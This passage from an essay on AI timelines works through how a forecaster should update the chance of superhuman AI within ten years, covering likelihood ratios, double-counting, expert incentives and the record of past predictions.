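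The neuroscientist might answer that ignorance should move her median too. Allen and Greaves gave one reason for this, arguing that each discovery about the brain reveals more work. If she doubles both her spread and her median, to 40 years, the ten-year chance goes back to 8%. But to justify a later median, he has to show that the unknown work will probably take longer than she assumed, not just that a lot is unknown.

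How the probability is spread over time also matters. If surpassing human intelligence depended on one discovery that was equally likely in any year, a median of 20 years would mean a chance of about 3.4% a year and 29% within ten years.

Some founders of AI described their uncertainty as a ratio. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old forecasts to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, found that in 1959 Good expected a really useful artificial brain in "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided one was built within a century. If he meant that factor as one standard deviation, his spread was about 0.4 on a natural log scale, which implied only a 0.3% chance of a wait of more than 60 years. A spread of 1.0 would have implied a chance of about 14%, or about 9% if waits of more than a century are excluded, as in Good's forecast.

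John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was far less certain. In 1977 he said it would take "five to 500 years". The midpoint of that range on a log scale is 50 years, which gives a median date of 2027. If he was 90% sure of the range and his uncertainty was lognormal, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 in natural log units, the chance of it happening within the first ten years was about one in eight.

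### How far each argument moves the figure

The forecaster keeps her median of 20 years and the wider spread, so her starting chance is 24.4%. The decimal is there only to make small changes visible.

The argument from bare mystery is that nobody understands how the brain produces intelligence. To weigh it, she asks how probable this ignorance would be if superhuman AI were less than ten years away, and how probable it would be otherwise. She thinks the brain would very likely still be mysterious in both cases, and chooses 0.95 and 0.99. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96. She converts her chance to odds, multiplies by this ratio and converts back:

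24.4 ÷ 75.6 = 0.323

0.323 × 0.96 = 0.310

0.310 ÷ (1 + 0.310) = 23.7%

The change is less than one percentage point. It would be much larger for someone convinced that engineers must understand the brain before they can match it, because that person would expect neuroscientists to have most of the explanation already if superhuman AI were less than ten years away. Replacing 0.95 with 0.30 to reflect that expectation lowers the chance to 8.9%. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the premise that engineers must understand the brain first, and the success of language models has weakened that premise.

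A critic who names a necessary property, such as learning from few examples, has to defend both of the claims that Kokotajlo asked for: that AI needs the property and that engineers won't find it soon. Our forecaster thinks it 50% likely that superhuman AI needs this property. If it does, she thinks it 60% likely that nobody will find out how to supply it within ten years. The chance that it prevents superhuman AI for the whole period is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If her starting figure ignored this obstacle, she should keep only the other 70% of it:

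24.4% × 0.7 = 17.1%

An impossibility argument, such as Landgrebe and Smith's, reduces the chance to zero if it is sound. The forecaster gives it a 5% chance of being sound, so she multiplies her starting figure by 0.95, which gives 23.2%.

| Argument | Her inputs | Chance within ten years | Inputs a convinced critic might choose | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare mystery | 0.95 if near, 0.99 if not | 23.7% | 0.30 if near, 0.99 if not | 8.9% |
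| Necessary property | 50% needed, 60% unsolved if needed | 17.1% | 90% needed, 90% unsolved if needed | 4.6% |
| Impossibility | 5% likely to be sound | 23.2% | 90% likely to be sound | 2.4% |

The impossibility argument has the most dramatic conclusion, but it moves the forecaster's estimate less than a named property that machines lack, because she doubts that the argument is sound. It also affects claims about the distant future, since machines will never match the mind if the argument is right, whereas a missing property only delays them until somebody finds it.

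A convinced critic can use any of these arguments to reach a very low probability. The calculation can't prove him wrong, but it shows which inputs he has to defend. To reach 4.6% by naming a property that AI lacks, he must be very confident both that AI needs it and that a decade of well-funded research won't supply it.

### Counting the same thing twice

She would reach 17.1% only if her starting figure had ignored the missing property. It may not have. People often choose a median as late as 20 years because they suspect that something important is missing, and someone who then subtracts for the missing thing has counted it twice. Suppose she had already allowed a 15% chance that this property would block AI for ten years. She should first remove that allowance and then apply the full 30%:

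24.4% ÷ 0.85 × 0.7 = 20.1%

If she had already allowed the full 30%, she should not change her figure at all.

Critics can also count the same obstacle several times under different names. One discovery might enable AI to learn from few examples, learn on the job and adapt to unfamiliar situations, even though these sound like separate properties. If the forecaster treated ten such properties as independent obstacles, each with a 30% chance of blocking AI, her 24.4% estimate would fall to 0.7%. Kokotajlo's imaginary sceptic of 1895 could have used the same method to argue, wrongly, that people would never fly.

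Optimists make the same mistake with good news. Suppose she reads about a new record in programming, another in mathematics and a rise in AI companies' revenue, and thinks each is twice as likely if superhuman AI is near. If the three were independent, they would multiply her odds by eight and raise her chance to 72%. If they all reflect one better generation of language models, her odds should only double, which gives 39%. The right figure is probably in between, because success in one field does not guarantee success in another.

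### Who counts as an expert

Most people would ask experts for inputs such as the 50% and the 60%, but neuroscientists and AI researchers know different things. A neuroscientist can explain how much the brain depends on learning from few examples and whether it has a special mechanism for it. An AI researcher knows better how quickly the amount of data artificial networks need is falling. Since nobody has built a superhuman AI, neither can say from experience whether every such system must be able to learn from few examples. It makes sense to ask each about the part of the problem they study, and to give less weight to either's predicted date for superhuman AI.

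In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used psychological research to explain why predicted dates for human-level AI are unreliable. Experts judge well when they repeat a task often, soon learn whether they were right and can break the problem into parts. The first human-level AI can arrive only once, and most people who predict its date get no useful feedback. Armstrong and Sotala advised experts to break the problem into parts and state their reasoning as a model, because simple models often predict better than the experts who design them.

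An expert's field may have little effect on their forecast. Murphy and colleagues divided their panel of 339 experts into computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry, and found only small differences between the groups' forecasts. But none of the groups consisted of neuroscientists, so we can't tell from this whether neuroscientists would disagree with the rest.

Heads of AI companies and academics both have reasons to skew their forecasts. Company heads can attract investors by promising superintelligence soon. Armstrong and Sotala point out that a date about 20 years away is convenient for an academic, because it is near enough to make the work seem important but too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them during their career. According to Muehlhauser, the AI researcher Patrick Winston admitted in the early 1980s that his colleagues had been "locked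 into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was scarce.

Incentives have not always favoured early dates. After the failures of the 1960s, many AI researchers avoided bold predictions, and in 1984 a group of senior researchers publicly warned their colleagues that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter". Neuroscientists benefit if governments believe that AI cannot advance without more brain research, though Markram's promise to build a brain in ten years shows that they can also have reasons to overpromise.

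Incentives like these weaken a forecast as evidence without making it false. A forecaster should give more weight to statements against the speaker's own interest, such as Zenil's admission that people he had long disagreed with were more right than he had believed.

### The record of past predictions

Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 and reduced each to a single year. Many of the dates were fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifetime.

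Their best-known result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains and both of them agree. They had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, thinking it recorded whether an expert had made a prediction when it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

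Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who made them. AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. People may choose to work on AGI because they already expect it soon, so the difference does not show that they know more. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a version of this collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s or people questioned by one interviewer. The patterns may therefore be poor evidence of what most researchers believed.

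An honest forecaster could keep predicting AI in about 20 years, even though the habit looks like wishful thinking. Someone who thought a missing discovery had a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year would answer "20 years" every year until it came. The long wait is better evidence against that belief than the repeated prediction, because at 3.4% a year, the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without the discovery is only about 10%.

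### Famous optimists and a famous critic

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He also wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. People often quote this as a failed forecast of human-level AI, but Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant that. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. Even so, machines in 1980 could not do all the work a man can do.

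Other famous examples of hype are weaker evidence. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another of the founders, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky said the reporter had made this up, and the article contains enough other errors to make his denial plausible. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is a better guide to opinion at the time. Asked about a machine with adult human intelligence, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. No such machine existed by 2022, so nearly 60% of respondents expected it too soon, but the largest group was right.

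Critics who are right about current AI methods, even for decades, may still be poor guides to what machines will eventually do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI in 1965, when most researchers were trying to write down explicit rules for thinking. He argued that people rely on an informal sense of what matters in a situation, which such rules could not capture. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be weak but concluded that it was largely correct, and mostly for the right reasons. However, Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of his day. Taken literally, those statements rule out today's neural networks, which run on digital computers and learn without a programmer's rules.

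Kurzweil is harder to grade because his most important dates are still ahead. Armstrong and Sotala quote his prediction that a computer will pass Turing's test by 2029, which is at least clear enough to be proved wrong. His expectation in 2010 that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades looks much less likely to come true. If a computer passes the test by 2029 anyway, he will deserve credit for the date but less for his reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his predictions among its five case studies, along with Dreyfus's critique and the 1956 conference that launched the field. It concludes that experts were generally overconfident and that predictions of all kinds needed more uncertainty.

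### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2022, AI has mostly progressed faster than cautious forecasters expected. That year the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI questions, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

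The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Individual forecasters also did no better than extending the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

These results also show how easily counting the same evidence twice can mislead. On each of the four AI questions, the specialists gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. But all four outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the fair ratio is much smaller.

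Experts have underestimated progress since then too. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It also warned that the problems change over time, and a reader pointed out that the score meant five correct answers out of 15, only two more than earlier models had solved between them.

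Earlier forecasts did not show the same bias. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Forecasters may have been too cautious since 2022 because progress sped up, and they could make the opposite mistake if it slows.

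Some heads of AI companies have already predicted when AI will surpass human intelligence. Murphy and colleagues quote a December 2024 post in which Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. No system did so by then. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, so his later date is still a year away.

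### What forecasters missed about the Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished *grind*, the steady work that money and people can speed up, from *insight*, a new idea that nobody can schedule. Managers can estimate how long grind will take. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, and they asked how anyone could estimate when that would happen. McCarthy thought AI needed both, insight first, in the proportion of "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project".

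Forecasters badly misjudged the date of the Riemann proof. Just before Alpöge announced it in November 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s, according to thezvi. The newsletter also reports that Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement. Some of the Metaculus forecasts were probably out of date, since people don't always revise their answers. A median of 2035 also doesn't rule out 2026. If the chance were the same every year, a median nine years away would imply about a 7% chance in the first year. One surprising event therefore doesn't show that everyone who gave a later date was careless.

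Other forecasts about AI in mathematics used slightly different criteria. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, and 60% by 2040. The question required the Clay institute to accept the solution, so the institute's two-year wait applied, as the forecaster Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mainly for this reason, he gave only 2% for 2027, but he gave 40% for 2030. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, but that question required the AI to work independently, so Alpöge's partnership with Claude would not have counted.

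How far a surprise like the Riemann proof should raise the forecaster's probability that superhuman AI is near depends on how much more likely the proof is if superhuman AI is near than if it is not. If she thinks a proof in 2026 had a 5% chance if it is near and 1% if not, her 24.4% rises to 62%. If she thinks the chances were 5% and 4%, it rises only to 29%, although the proof would be surprising in both cases. Some researchers in the 1950s overestimated how strong this kind of evidence would be from chess. They thought a program that mastered the game would have reached the core of human thought, but chess turned out to need much less.

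The proof seems to have moved a betting market on P versus NP, another Millennium problem. The market's probability of a solution before 2028 rose in a week from 5% to more than 50%, according to a post quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Justifying that rise would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 19. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, called the rise an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

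The proof may still make future progress easier to predict. If companies can get some mathematical insight by running more copies of a model, they can schedule part of the work that nobody could schedule before. How large a part depends on how much people like Alpöge, who chose the approach, contributed to the proof.

### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Some people object that a figure such as 24% is meaningless here. A gambler can say that a die has a one-in-six chance of showing a three because she can roll it thousands of times. AI can surpass human intelligence for the first time only once, if at all, so nobody can count how often it happens in similar cases. Deutsch's argument strengthens the objection, because if the date depends on an idea that nobody has had, there seems to be nothing to calculate a probability from, and the figure is just a hunch presented as a measurement.

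One reply is that people can score probabilities for single events by grouping many different events. If a forecaster gives a 20% probability to each of a hundred unrelated events, about twenty of them should happen. The *Brier score* also measures each forecast separately. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. For the gold medal in 2025, the specialists' 8.6% scores (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores about 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

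People who refuse to give a probability still have to make this kind of judgement. A student choosing a career and a government planning its schools both have to decide how seriously to take the possibility of superhuman AI by 2036. If they ignore it completely, they act as if its probability were close to zero. Stating a probability at least lets other people challenge it.

However, the objection is right about precision. Forecasts of next year's test scores are easy to check, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation in its 2022 tournament between accuracy on short-term questions and views about long-term risks. A good record on one-year questions is therefore limited evidence about a forecast for 2036. Many forecasters are also overconfident. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers to 30 questions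 about AI, and judged the readers probably overconfident, although it was too early to score their answers.

For these reasons, the forecaster would do better to report "somewhere between 15% and 25%" than 17.1%. The difference between 24.4% and 23.7% is far smaller than her uncertainty about the starting figure. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the brain's mysteriousness alone should barely change her estimate, while good evidence that AI lacks a necessary property should change it noticeably. If the objection were strong enough to rule out her 24%, it would also rule out a critic's claim that superhuman AI is very unlikely within ten years.

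### Typical errors, and what should change a forecast

Optimists tend to support an early date with the existence proof, which doesn't imply any date. They also commit what a 1982 *Fortune* article, quoted by Muehlhauser, called the "first-step fallacy" by taking a simple program's success as a sign that a useful thinking machine will follow. Many also give ranges that are too narrow, as Good did.

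Critics more often treat "we don't know" as if it meant "not soon". Some name a new property that intelligence requires whenever a machine acquires the last one, without admitting that their earlier argument failed. Others cite sixty years of failed predictions as if they were evidence against every future date, although experts have also erred by underestimating AI, as some did in 2022.

Both sides can guard against these errors by saying in advance what would change their minds. Suppose our forecaster plans to check at the end of 2028 whether an AI system can hold a professional job for six months and improve at it as a good new employee would. She gives this a 40% chance if superhuman AI is less than ten years away and 10% if it isn't. If a system passes, her estimate that superhuman AI is less than ten years away rises from 24.4% to 56%. If none does, it should fall to about 18%. She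 can't dismiss a failure as uninformative, because if a pass would raise her estimate, a failure has to lower it.

Other results should also raise her estimate. If an AI chose an important research problem and a way to attack it without an expert's guidance, that would remove the main doubt about the Riemann proof. It would be just as informative if independent judges, without knowing who had produced the work, preferred an AI's results to human ones on tasks that no program can check. Continued doubling of METR's time horizons on a new set of much longer tasks would be equally informative.

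A forecaster should lower her estimate if progress on new, unpublished tests stalls while companies keep spending more on training. She should also lower it if several well-funded groups work for years on one specific weakness, such as learning on the job, and make little progress. A discovery in neuroscience could move her estimate either way. If a single living neuron passed the digit-recognition test that Beniaguev's group proposed, matching the brain would look harder. If neuroscientists worked out how the brain learns from so few examples, engineers might be able to copy the method.
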